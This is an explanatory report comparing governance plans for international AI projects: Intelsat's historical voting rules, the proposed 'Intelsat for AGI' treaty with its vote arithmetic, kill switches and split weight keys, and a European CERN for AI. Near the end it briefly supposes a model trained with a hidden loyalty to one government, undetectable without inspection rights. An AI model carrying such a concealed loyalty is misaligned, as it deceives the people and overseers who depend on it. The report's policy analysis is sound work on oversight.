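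The United States shared control mostly for political reasons. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and the government hoped to win influence in developing countries by connecting them first. The telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network only for rich countries. Imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and the system needed their permission for ground stations on their territory. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized they lacked the technology and bargained for the best terms they could get.

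The United States chose its negotiating partners with votes in mind. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where developing countries would probably have demanded one vote per state. It also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

### The interim rules of 1964

A committee governed the system under an interim agreement. Each member had a percentage quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0 percent. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, and twelve smaller European members shared the remaining 9.9. The United States therefore owed $122 million of the planned $200 million cost.

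Negotiators derived the quotas from estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometers, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

Forethought puts the original US share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex and a journal note, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), both list 61.0 percent. The difference determines whether the United States could lose its majority as new members joined. Later members could receive up to 17 percent in total, with the founders' quotas shrinking in proportion, which would reduce a 61.0 percent share to 50.6 percent and a 60.1 percent share to 49.9 percent.

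The committee tried to act unanimously. If it couldn't, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast. Fourteen kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the prices users paid, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 votes in 1964. For a few of these, the margin dropped to 8.5 votes if the decision concerned the first global network and the committee had not reached it within sixty days.

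Suppose the United States wants one type of satellite for that network and all fifteen European members want another. Canada, Australia and Japan side with the United States, which brings its side to 69.5 votes, four short of the threshold. After sixty days the threshold falls to 69.5, and the same four countries can pass the American choice. The Europeans can never pass theirs, because all the members other than the United States have only 39 votes combined.

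| Decision in 1964 | Votes needed | Can the US pass it alone? | Can the US block it alone? | Can the Europeans block it together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of votes cast | Yes, if enough others attend | Yes | No |
| Fourteen important kinds | 73.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some of these after sixty days | 69.5 | No | Yes | No |

Even for ordinary decisions, the committee could meet only if the members present had 8.5 votes beyond the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, so the committee could meet even if every European member stayed away. Forethought explains that this lower margin was chosen to stop the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently while still requiring the United States to find some allied support.

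New members upset this balance because the required margins stayed fixed while the founders' quotas shrank. If newcomers took their full 17 percent, the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan would fall to about 7.1, too few to give the United States either margin. But the newcomers could supply 12.5 votes themselves, so the United States could pass an important decision even if every other founder opposed it.

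The United States exercised control through management as well as votes, because Comsat, which cast the US votes, also managed the system. It drafted the yearly budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose contractors, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. Comsat therefore held a majority on the committee that reviewed its own plans. However, its management fee was one of the fourteen decisions that needed partners' support, so Comsat couldn't set it alone.

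Most Intelsat decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. Members may have compromised because they knew how a vote would go. Whether or not they did, the record gives little evidence of how the voting rules would have worked under repeated, serious disagreement.

### The definitive rules of 1973

The permanent agreement opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It divided power among three voting bodies and a director general, who ran the organization and answered to the Board of Governors (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981).

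| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main work | Threshold for matters of substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Member governments | One each | Long-term policy, treaty amendments | Two-thirds of those present and voting |
| Meeting of Signatories | The investors, usually national telephone authorities | One each | General rules on access and charges | Two-thirds of those present and voting |
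| Board of Governors | About twenty governors for the larger investors and groups of smaller ones, plus up to five for regional groups | By use of the network, up to 40 percent | Satellites, contracts, budgets | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |

The treaty gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories. *Communication Breakdown* (Katkin 2005), a legal history of Intelsat's privatization, also describes the voting as one vote each, but Forethought describes it as weighted. Only the Board used weighted votes, and it made most of the decisions about building and running the network.

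The companion operating agreement, which the Macao Government Printing Bureau has published, required each member's share of the investment to match its share of satellite use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member owed over the previous six months. A governor's votes came from the part of the investment share that reflected public services such as telephone calls. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally, regardless of investment.

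On a board of twenty where the United States accounted for half of all use, the cap would cut its vote to 40 percent and leave the other nineteen governors with 60 percent. To pass a satellite contract, the United States would need another 26.7 percent, from at least three governors. If it opposed the contract, the others couldn't reach two-thirds, but any seventeen of them could approve it through the "all but three" route, regardless of their shares. The United States would therefore need three other governors to be sure of blocking anything, having lost the veto it held under the interim rules.

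The amendment rule followed the same idea. After a two-thirds vote in the Assembly, an amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including holders of two-thirds of the investment. It could also pass if 85 percent of the states ratified it, whatever they had invested. Katkin counts 85 founding states, so 73 of them could have ratified an amendment without the United States, and it would have bound every state that stayed in the organization.

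### How American control declined

The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements to replace it by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The founders hoped to have a new agreement in force by 1970, but the old one stayed in effect until they had a replacement, so delay favored the United States. The new agreement took effect three years later than they had hoped.

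The United States could have blocked the new terms, because they needed approval from states that held two-thirds of the quotas. According to Forethought, American negotiators had knowingly traded later influence for early control because they wanted to decide the first large question, the type of satellite, and expected the American technological lead to shrink. Shifflet (1985), in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*, argues instead that the United States meant Comsat to run the system indefinitely and expected to keep its technological monopoly. Shifflet's argument begins with the 1962 law, two years before the promise to renegotiate, so the two accounts may partly describe different moments. Both accounts also fit Forethought's report that the negotiators tried to prolong the interim period as long as possible.

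Comsat's management contract ended in 1979. After that, the US share could fall without another negotiation, because votes were based on traffic and other countries' traffic was growing. Comsat held 19 percent of the investment in 1996, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office, and about 22 percent in 1999, according to Katkin. At 22 percent, the United States needed allies with more than 11.3 percent of the votes just to keep the remaining members below two-thirds.

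The United States still had considerable power outside the voting rules. Under the 1973 agreement, a member that planned a separate international satellite system had to consult the Assembly about the economic harm to Intelsat. Katkin calls this requirement a veto but doubts that Intelsat could enforce it, and the treaty text provides only for recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan declared that the national interest required separate systems. Intelsat adopted a resolution against them by 108 states to one, with only the United States opposed, but American regulators soon licensed competitors.

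By 2000 more than 200 commercial communications satellites were in geostationary orbit (where a satellite stays above the same point on Earth), and Intelsat owned only nineteen of them. Congress then passed a law requiring Intelsat to privatize. At the time, the United States had about a fifth of the votes on Intelsat's Board. Many developing countries worried that they would lose service or come under American trade policy. A small treaty organization, ITSO, remained to monitor the private company's public service obligations, but it has no satellites.

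### Forethought's case for the analogy

Forethought cites Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic importance. It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, which is a stricter definition than some other proposals use. Forethought expects AGI to be mainly commercial, as satellite communications were, whereas existing plans usually take CERN or the Manhattan Project as their model.

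Intelsat appeals as a model in large part because it was set up quickly. The founders signed the interim agreement two years after Congress passed the satellite law, and the network reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Forethought attributes this speed to American urgency, a small group of negotiators and the decision to postpone the hardest disputes. It also thinks the voting rules show that a leading country can keep primary control while giving its allies real influence. A joint project might also change what gets built, as Intelsat did when the US government pushed for geostationary satellites over the lower-orbit system AT&T preferred. The geostationary network needed cheaper ground stations and suited poorer countries better.

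Forethought concedes four differences.

- AGI could be worth far more than satellites. A small share might then be enough to attract allies, but the project would need to share its benefits widely to avoid dangerous inequality.
- AGI matters more to the military, so the United States may be less willing to share it.
- Governments had developed much of the satellite technology themselves, while private companies lead in AI and own most of the chips.
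- The United States depends more on its allies for AI, especially on the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Allies could demand better terms, and negotiations might take longer.

It concludes that these differences don't rule out the model, and that the dependence on allies makes an agreement more attractive to the United States. But one of its suggestions for dealing with the military problem conflicts with that dependence. Limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would exclude Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies give the allies much of their bargaining power. Its other suggestion is to give a few founders full access and later members limited access. That might let Taiwan and the Netherlands in, but they would have good reason to demand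 the same terms as the founders.

Intelsat also avoided much of the problem of military use, because its 1973 agreement didn't apply to separate systems that members built solely for national security, and armed forces ran their own satellites. A similar exception in an AGI treaty would let members train military AI outside the project, and that AI could be as dangerous as anything trained inside it.

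The promise to renegotiate may also be harder to copy. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse such a bargain if it expected its lead to grow. The lead could be more likely to grow in an AGI project if the project's own models sped up its research.

Forethought doesn't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN. It leaves membership, voting shares and enforcement for later work. Nick Bostrom raises further objections to the model in Open Global Investment (2025).

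### A network that needed no safety authority

Intelsat's committee approved launches, but neither treaty gave an independent body the power to stop work on safety grounds. A satellite network didn't need such a body, because nobody had to judge whether a satellite was too dangerous to build. A failed launch cost money and delayed service, and the members agreed not to hold one another liable for such losses.

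The sixty-day rule made sense under these conditions, since a long dispute over satellite types could do more harm than a poor choice. In an AGI project, the rule would work against caution, because allies who thought a training run unsafe could delay it for two months, and then a smaller coalition could approve it without new evidence of safety. The Board's later rules required the same supermajority to halt a program under way as to approve one.

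## Intelsat for AGI (2026): a 52 percent US share, two-thirds votes and shared keys

Intelsat for AGI would be an American-led organization that hires AI companies to build AGI. Member countries would have votes in proportion to their equity. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, set out the plan in January 2026 in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a research note with a plain-English draft treaty attached. The note fills in most of what the earlier report on the satellite organization left open. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but gives them so that readers have something concrete to criticize.

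The note defines AGI more strictly than most writers do, because it also requires the AI to match people at every level of expertise and work more cheaply than they can. After building AGI, the project would go on to build superintelligence.

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI development, at least for a short time, and a limit on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The monopoly would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Both features depend on how much the other members can do when they disagree with the United States.

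### Members, seats and shares

The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify because they belong to the Five Eyes alliance, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because the chip industry depends on their companies.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a founder. MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely, but Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for chip factories. China isn't a founder either, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse, but the founders would invite it to join later. Other countries, the European Union and companies worth more than $1 trillion could also join later.

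| Holder | Share of equity | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Other buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and the staged sales help pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals can buy shares and collect profits, but they can't vote. MacAskill gives the United States a majority to make the proposal more feasible, reasoning that the most likely alternative to a joint project is one the United States dominates anyway.

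A country is in good standing if it hasn't trained very large models without permission and hasn't attacked a member. Countries in good standing get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members can also buy advanced chips. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

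A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 percent of the investment. The note doesn't specify how the eight smaller founders would split their 15 percent. If they split it equally, each would have 1.875 percent and a seat. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and no seat.

It is also unclear who would cast the votes attached to the reserved 10 percent. Even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9 percent from it. These shares are also gifts, so they may not count as investment. The treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit members get in addition to those of good standing, which suggests that non-members have no vote. But it also ties votes to equity, with an exception only for companies and individuals.

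Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reasons for fixed, unequal votes. If votes followed population, a country could use advanced technology to multiply its citizens, biological or digital, and outvote everyone else. With one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought concedes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate as populations change.

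### Two versions of the major decisions

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make or block them alone, since the other members together never have more than 48 percent. Allies have influence only over major decisions. Forethought's main proposal and the treaty differ in which major decisions they list and how members vote on them.

| Decision | Main proposal | Draft treaty |
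|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model | Major | Major |
| Releasing model weights | Major | Major |
| Setting the AI's values | Major for fundamental aspects | Major for constraints on its constitution |
| Choosing the company that builds AGI | Not listed | Major |
| Passing intellectual property to companies | Not listed | Major |
| Excluding a willing applicant | Not listed | Major |
| Ruling on a non-member's good standing | Not listed | Major |
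| Enforcing the agreements | Not listed | Major |
| Amending the treaty | Not listed | Major |
| Adopting a scaling policy | Not mentioned | Two-thirds of votes |
| Approving the budget | Not listed | Not listed |
| Starting or pausing a training run | Not listed | Not listed |
| **Vote needed for a major decision** | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Two-thirds of votes |

The main proposal therefore requires a double majority, while the treaty requires only a supermajority. MacAskill presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same plan, so it probably leaves out the founder count by mistake. But the omission changes the balance of power a great deal, as the arithmetic below shows.

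Both lists are introduced with the word "include", so they may be incomplete. The note has no procedure for deciding whether an unlisted matter is major. If members settled that question by an ordinary vote, the United States would decide which of its own decisions needed allied support. Intelsat's board handled a similar problem by requiring a two-thirds vote to overrule the chairman on whether a matter was procedural or substantive, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

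Intelsat for AGI would let the United States set the budget alone, even though the smaller founders would also pay into it. This is surprising because Intelsat's interim rules required partners' votes on both budgets and launches, and the overview finds that international organizations usually apply their strictest rules to money, security and amendments. ITER, the fusion project, gives the European Union 45.6 percent of the votes and six other members 9.1 percent each, but its budget needs unanimity.

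The rule on values also covers only part of the AI's constitution, the document that sets out the values and priorities its developers train into it. Under the treaty, setting constraints on this document takes two-thirds of the votes. One such constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. Nothing requires a major vote on the rest of the text. *AGI and World Government* suggests that the governing board would have the final word wherever the constitution is unclear. If the board treats such rulings as ordinary decisions, the United States would interpret the constitution by itself.

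### What two-thirds means in practice

Forethought's note gives the shares but doesn't work out which countries could pass or block a major decision. The calculations here are this report's own, and the results depend mostly on how much of the equity outside the founding group carries votes.

If all shares are voted, a major decision needs 66.7 percent of the vote. The United States has 52 percent, so it needs another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15 points between them. If they split those points equally and no country outside the founding group votes with the United States, it needs all eight, and any one of them can block the decision.

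The United States could also seek support from countries outside the founding group, which hold the other 33 votes. Under the treaty's two-thirds rule, it could pass a decision with 14.7 of those votes and no support from the other founders. Even voting together, the countries outside the group couldn't block the nine founders, who hold 67 votes, because 33 votes is just short of the third they need.

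The position changes if companies buy the 23 percent or if nobody has bought it yet, assuming the two-thirds threshold applies only to shares that can vote.

| Who can vote besides the founders | Total votes | US share | Votes needed | Extra votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of all 33 points | 100 | 52.0% | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| Only countries that bought the 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 60.0 | 8.0 |
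| Only holders of the reserved 10 points | 77 | 67.5% | 51.3 | None |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% | 44.7 | None |

In the last two cases, the United States passes the two-thirds test alone. It loses this power once countries have bought more than one of the 23 points of equity for sale if the reserved shares carry votes, or more than 11 if they don't.

The timing favors the United States. The project sells its equity in stages, so the unsold part is largest at the beginning. That is also when members would choose the first contractor, write the first constraints on the AI's constitution and adopt the scaling policy. Under the treaty text, the United States could make all of these choices before any buyer had a vote. It might also be able to amend the treaty alone.

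The main proposal's founder count prevents this. Approval requires two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States needs five others, and any four founders can block. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. When the United States has enough votes by itself, the founder count is the only check in the voting rules.

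When all equity holders vote, the United States and five partners with equal shares would have 61.4 votes. They would satisfy the founder count but still need 5.3 more votes to reach two-thirds.

The treaty's wording could also mean that the threshold is two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it can vote. Shares owned by companies would then, in effect, always count as votes against. If only founders could vote, a decision would need 66.7 of their 67 percentage points, and every founder would have a veto if the eight partners held equal shares. Depending on the reading, the United States could therefore decide alone or need the agreement of all eight partners. Drafters could avoid the ambiguity by copying Intelsat's interim rule, which required a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member.

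The other members cannot overrule the United States under any reading of the voting rules. With 52 percent of the vote, it can block every major decision, including enforcement. If the United States trained a forbidden model outside the project, the others would need American votes to punish it.

### Control of training and the missing safety judge

Deploying a model counts as a major decision, but starting or pausing a training run doesn't, so by default an ordinary majority decides those questions. With its 52 percent share, the United States could start a run that every other member thought reckless, or refuse to pause one.

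The other members couldn't vote for a pause, although the power to pause is central to MacAskill's argument. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI closer. MacAskill accepts this because a developer far ahead of its rivals could stop and start as it chose. Even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, when AI improves extremely fast because AI systems do the research. MacAskill argues that these systems could do far more safety work than people can do now, so a month gained at that stage is worth more than a month gained earlier.

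The vote on deployment may also come too late. Neither list distinguishes use inside the project from release to outside users. If "when to deploy a model" covers internal use, four founders could stop a new model from working on its successor, at least under the main proposal. If it covers only outside release, the United States could let the model do AI research for months before its partners voted.

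The treaty's main protection here is one sentence that would require AI development to follow a responsible scaling policy adopted by two-thirds of the votes. AI companies use the term "responsible scaling policy" for a commitment to test models as they become more capable, and to hold back training or use when their safeguards are inadequate.

A strict policy could bind the United States. It might require a training run to stop, without a vote, if a test showed that the model could help make biological weapons. If changing the policy took another two-thirds vote, an American government that wanted to continue couldn't rewrite it alone, as long as enough other shares voted. A vague policy would leave the decision with the ordinary majority. The treaty doesn't specify what the policy must contain or what vote is needed to change it, and it's unclear whether training could begin before members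 had agreed on a policy.

The treaty names no independent safety authority, a role that some other proposals give to a dedicated safety board. It defines "safe" models as ones that developers have tested extensively to minimize the risk of losing control, and that can't help anyone carry out catastrophic plans. It assigns nobody to certify that a model meets this definition. The contractor could run the tests and the project's own board could judge the results, but the contractor would have a commercial interest in passing, and the United States would have a majority on the board.

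The only experts with a formal role sit on a committee that would determine, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. Their ruling affects how long the interim treaty lasts, because its permanent replacement is due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. *AGI and World Government* defends this delay by arguing that people will design better institutions after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. The draft has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline. It also doesn't specify who appoints the committee, so the country that benefits most from the interim shares may also choose the people who decide when the five years begin.

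### Training outside the project

The board would also control some training outside the project. Under the treaty, members may train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations only if the project approves and inspectors verify that the model won't be able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The project can change the 10^27 limit. Forethought's summary describes a stricter rule, a ban on all frontier training outside the project.

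Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* explains why the monopoly is narrow. MacAskill regards the automation of AI research as the most worrying capability, because it could turn gradual progress into a sudden jump and a small lead into a decisive one. A narrow monopoly would also let companies profit from other large models, which would make the plan more acceptable to industry.

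Inspectors would test models regularly during training, or supervisors from the project would work inside the companies. Only a few companies can afford such large training runs, so MacAskill thinks close oversight is feasible. Penalties could include prison or a ban on training more models.

A reader of the note doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. MacAskill partly anticipates this objection by comparing the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though legislators can't list every kind of fraud in advance. But courts interpret fraud laws, and the treaty doesn't provide for a court. The treaty also doesn't list approving an outside run or changing the limit as major decisions, so the United States, with its 52 percent share, could approve a run by an American company and refuse a similar one by a European company. Taking action against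 a country that ignored the refusal would require a major vote.

MacAskill also acknowledges the risk that outsiders could take a permitted model and train it a little more until it had the forbidden abilities. If that proved easy, the project might have to return to a general ban.

### Data centers, kill switches and split keys

MacAskill worries that the United States could ignore the votes and take full control of the hardware once the project had created AGI. The main proposal therefore adds physical checks, but the draft treaty includes only one of them, the division of computing power.

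Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where electricity is relatively cheap and new power supplies are easier to build. The other half would be in other founding countries. If the United States left and seized the chips on its territory, the project would lose half of them. But the treaty's wording places the second half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries", and since the United States is a founding member, a literal reading would allow all the chips to be in the United States.

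The data centers would also have kill switches, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to them. The note doesn't define "access," which could mean very different things.

- If any founder can switch off any data center alone, all nine have a veto over training. New Zealand could stop a run that the United States had the votes to continue.
- If several founders must act together, the switch works like another vote, with a threshold that the note doesn't give.
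- If each founder can switch off only the data centers on its own soil, the others can't touch the American half.

The note also does not specify whether the switch turns the machines off or destroys them. This matters for safety because members could use a reversible switch to pause for a week while they investigated a warning sign, but a government would hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over an ambiguous test result. MacAskill intends the switches as a defense against an American takeover and does not discuss using them for a safety pause. However, if any founder could use a reversible switch alone, it would be the plan's strongest power to stop training.

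MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. A footnote gives a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time if it believes others are breaking the agreement. This threat would be weaker because, if ownership followed the founders' equity, the United States would still have about 78 percent of the chips after all eight partners had destroyed theirs. A larger allied fraction would make the threat more serious but give the United States more reason to object.

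Switching off a data center doesn't help if somebody has already copied the model. The main proposal therefore has the project encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Unlocking the weights would take two-thirds of the founders.

The note mentions one possible method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret such as an encryption key into pieces. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a polynomial curve of degree five. The project would choose a random degree-five curve whose value at zero was the key and give each founder one point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and recover the key. Five founders would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some curve through their five points.

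The keys would distribute power differently from the votes. Unlocking a model would take six of nine key pieces, and the United States would hold only one, so it would need five partners however much equity it owned. Any four founders could block the unlocking by refusing, even if the final treaty left out the founder count. The United States would also lose its veto, because six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it. An American negotiator might object to losing the veto more than to the kill switches.

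Split keys protect models in storage better than models in use. To train or run a model, its operators have to load usable weights into the chips, and the host government or the contractor might then be able to copy them. The note doesn't say how often founders would have to supply their pieces of the key. If every restart of a training run required six pieces, four worried founders could impose a pause by refusing to unlock the weights. If founders unlocked each model only once, at the start of its use, they would have no such check on that model afterward.

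Security also affects who can belong. In a forum discussion of Forethought's earlier Intelsat report, a reader argued that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. The reply was that membership could be limited, contractors and member governments would have to meet strong security standards, and founders could hold encrypted pieces of the weights. Member countries would also have less reason to build and publish rival systems. The reply added that some spread could be good because it reduces the concentration of power.

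### What each side gives up

The United States could try to build AGI alone, but MacAskill gives three reasons for it to share even this much control. Partners would share the cost, and researchers nervous about American dominance might be more willing to help. The United States would also secure its supply of chips, since allies could promise to serve the project first, or even to sell the most advanced chips only to it.

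MacAskill suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before they negotiate. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that governments are far from considering such threats today, but expects them to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all their power to whoever builds it first. The threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

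The allies' best source of influence over the United States is their control of the chip supply chain, and guaranteed chip deliveries are one of the main things they would offer in this bargain. After joining, they would depend much more on the founder count, the switches and the keys for influence. The draft treaty has none of the three, so if the final agreement followed it, the Netherlands and Japan might have less influence after signing than before.

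### Doubts and objections

MacAskill is unsure whether anyone should build an international project at all. The note tentatively calls it the most desirable feasible option, but MacAskill worries that it would be a very unusual form of government, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI do what people intend. He doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

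In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill defended the project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal path. He argued that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to do so together. He also argued that countries writing an AI's constitution jointly are less likely to produce an AI that obeys one head of state.

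This argument supports sharing control better than it supports the 52 percent share. The coalition protects against an authoritarian American government only if the other members can stop that government from misusing the project. They might block a constitution that made the AI loyal to the president. They would find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty trained into the model during a run the United States directed. To do so, they would need a right to inspect training, which the treaty doesn't give them.

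On LessWrong, one reader of Forethought's note called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, calculating that these countries would have 67 percent of the votes and could make every major decision against everyone else's wishes. That figure is too high because all nine founders together hold the 67 percent, and five countries would be too few to meet the main proposal's required number of founders. But countries outside the founding group have reason to worry, because they can never block the founders when the founders agree. In the early years under the treaty text, the United States might not even need the other four Five Eyes countries to make major decisions.

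The same reader doubted that China, Europe, South America or the Middle East would accept such terms, and preferred that people collaborate across borders as equals. MacAskill agrees that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks the United States wouldn't join with less influence. Some historical evidence supports that prediction. The overview of voting structures reports that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting. It also says that weighted voting increases the risk that powerful members will exploit weaker ones, and that members comply less with decisions made this way.

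Another reader asked what the plan could learn from the Baruch Plan, which would have created the Atomic Development Authority. The reader thought it failed because the arms race had already begun, as the AI race between the United States and China has now. Unlike the Baruch Plan, Intelsat for AGI could start without its main rival's agreement. But if China stayed out and kept training large models, the project's lead would shrink with every pause. MacAskill would make the lead very large and offer outsiders enough benefits that they would rather stay in good standing than race. China would have to give up frontier training in return for restricted access, a small share of the equity and promises from a board that the United States controls.

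A more sympathetic reader thought MacAskill worried too much about concentrating power in an international project. The reader argued that the risk falls considerably if several nations share control, whereas one private company could pull ahead of the others and become dominant. Even if several companies kept pace with one another, their chief executives might all be American and think alike, and they would check one another less than heads of government would. This is a good reason to compare the plan with realistic alternatives, but how much it favors Intelsat for AGI depends on whether negotiators keep the proposed number of founders and the physical checks.

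A reader of the newsletter edition suggested running the project through the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries that normally decides by unanimity. Under that rule, the United States would lose its power to act alone, and any member could block a training run, a deployment or a decision to stop.

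## Two plans for a laboratory without the United States: CERN for AI and the bridge-power partnership (2025)

Two plans from 2025 would create a joint laboratory without the United States. One, from a Brussels think tank, would bring European countries and a few partners together in an institution called CERN for AI. The other, from 29 researchers and policy specialists, is for mid-sized economies in general. Both groups want their countries to depend less on American and Chinese models, and neither proposes to ban training elsewhere.

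Without a ban like MAGIC's, a vote to pause would let American and Chinese companies pull further ahead. But an outvoted member would also lose less than in MAGIC, because it could still train its own model or buy access to someone else's.

### CERN for AI: members and money

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out the European plan in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. The laboratory would develop "trustworthy general-purpose AI", or reliable systems that can handle many tasks. This is a less ambitious goal than AGI, though they want the institution to be able to advance the world's most powerful systems one day. They expect the first three years to cost €30 billion to €35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centers.

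The plan borrows its research structure from ARPA, the American defense research agency whose work led to the internet. Programme Directors would run five-to-seven-year projects and have great freedom to award grants and choose partners. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the open research, while in-house teams at a secure central site would handle sensitive work and large models.

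Petropoulos and colleagues want member countries to set strategy but stay out of daily work, because governments that controlled program money might favor projects that helped their own industries. They point to the European Space Agency, where a council of states oversees strategy and a director general runs operations.

The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership would have two tiers.

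- Full members would vote and have access to the models in the upper security tier. They would pay substantially more and might have to meet stricter standards on democracy and human rights.
- Partial members would get lower-security research and products that run in the cloud. The plan mentions voting rights only for full members.

Petropoulos and colleagues also want rules for punishing members, from suspending their votes to expelling them. Grounds for expulsion would include passing on technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the institution's mission. They cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example of what can go wrong without such rules. However, they don't define obstruction or say who would judge it. If a country kept voting against larger training runs on safety grounds, other members might treat its votes as obstruction.

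### The three boards

| Body | Who sits on it | Who appoints them | What it does | Does its view bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per country, and possibly one from the European Commission | Each government nominates one person, whom a supermajority must approve | Hires and replaces the Executive Director, sets membership terms, approves significant decisions on scaling and release | Yes |
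| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts | The Member Representative Board chooses the first members, who then propose their successors for its approval | Audits strategic matters, drafts a plan for changing the institution's governance, advises on choosing programs | No |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts in relevant fields | The Member Representative Board, at staggered intervals | Advises on scaling and release, helps write the safety framework and audits compliance | Mostly no |

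Politicians would sit on the top board because Petropoulos and colleagues think AI has become a geopolitical matter. A board of scientists would look neutral but could invite covert influence. The two expert boards would give the politicians advice from outside the laboratory's staff.

The rule for approving representatives creates an unusual veto. If a supermajority must accept each nominee, a large enough minority can reject a government's choice. The plan doesn't specify whether the country would keep its vote while it looked for someone else.

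Two documents would guide the boards. One, the Safety and Security Framework, would be the laboratory's responsible scaling policy, building on those of the AI companies. A model that became skilled at synthetic biology, for instance, might need closer monitoring and better protection against theft. The laboratory's managers and the Scaling and Deployment Board would draft the framework, and the Member Representative Board would approve it.

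The Responsible Governance Plan would do something similar for the institution itself. It would list events that trigger new checks, such as extra oversight of a very large model release, so that members wouldn't have to invent rules under pressure. In one passage, Petropoulos and colleagues require both the Member Representative Board and the Executive Director to approve this plan, but in another they give final approval to the Board alone. Under the first version, the Executive Director could veto new limits on the director's own power.

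### One decision to scale up a model

Petropoulos and colleagues write that "ultimate control would remain with member countries". To see how far this is true, suppose an in-house team has built a large model and wants to train a successor with ten times as much computing power.

1. If the successor needs a new program, its director spends three months refining the proposal with a panel of independent experts. The panel then makes a recommendation to the institution's managers. If the work fits within an existing program, the team may be able to skip this stage.
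2. Five directors share responsibility for internal decisions, but the Executive Director has "overriding power" and can dismiss the other four. The Executive Director can therefore refuse the run.
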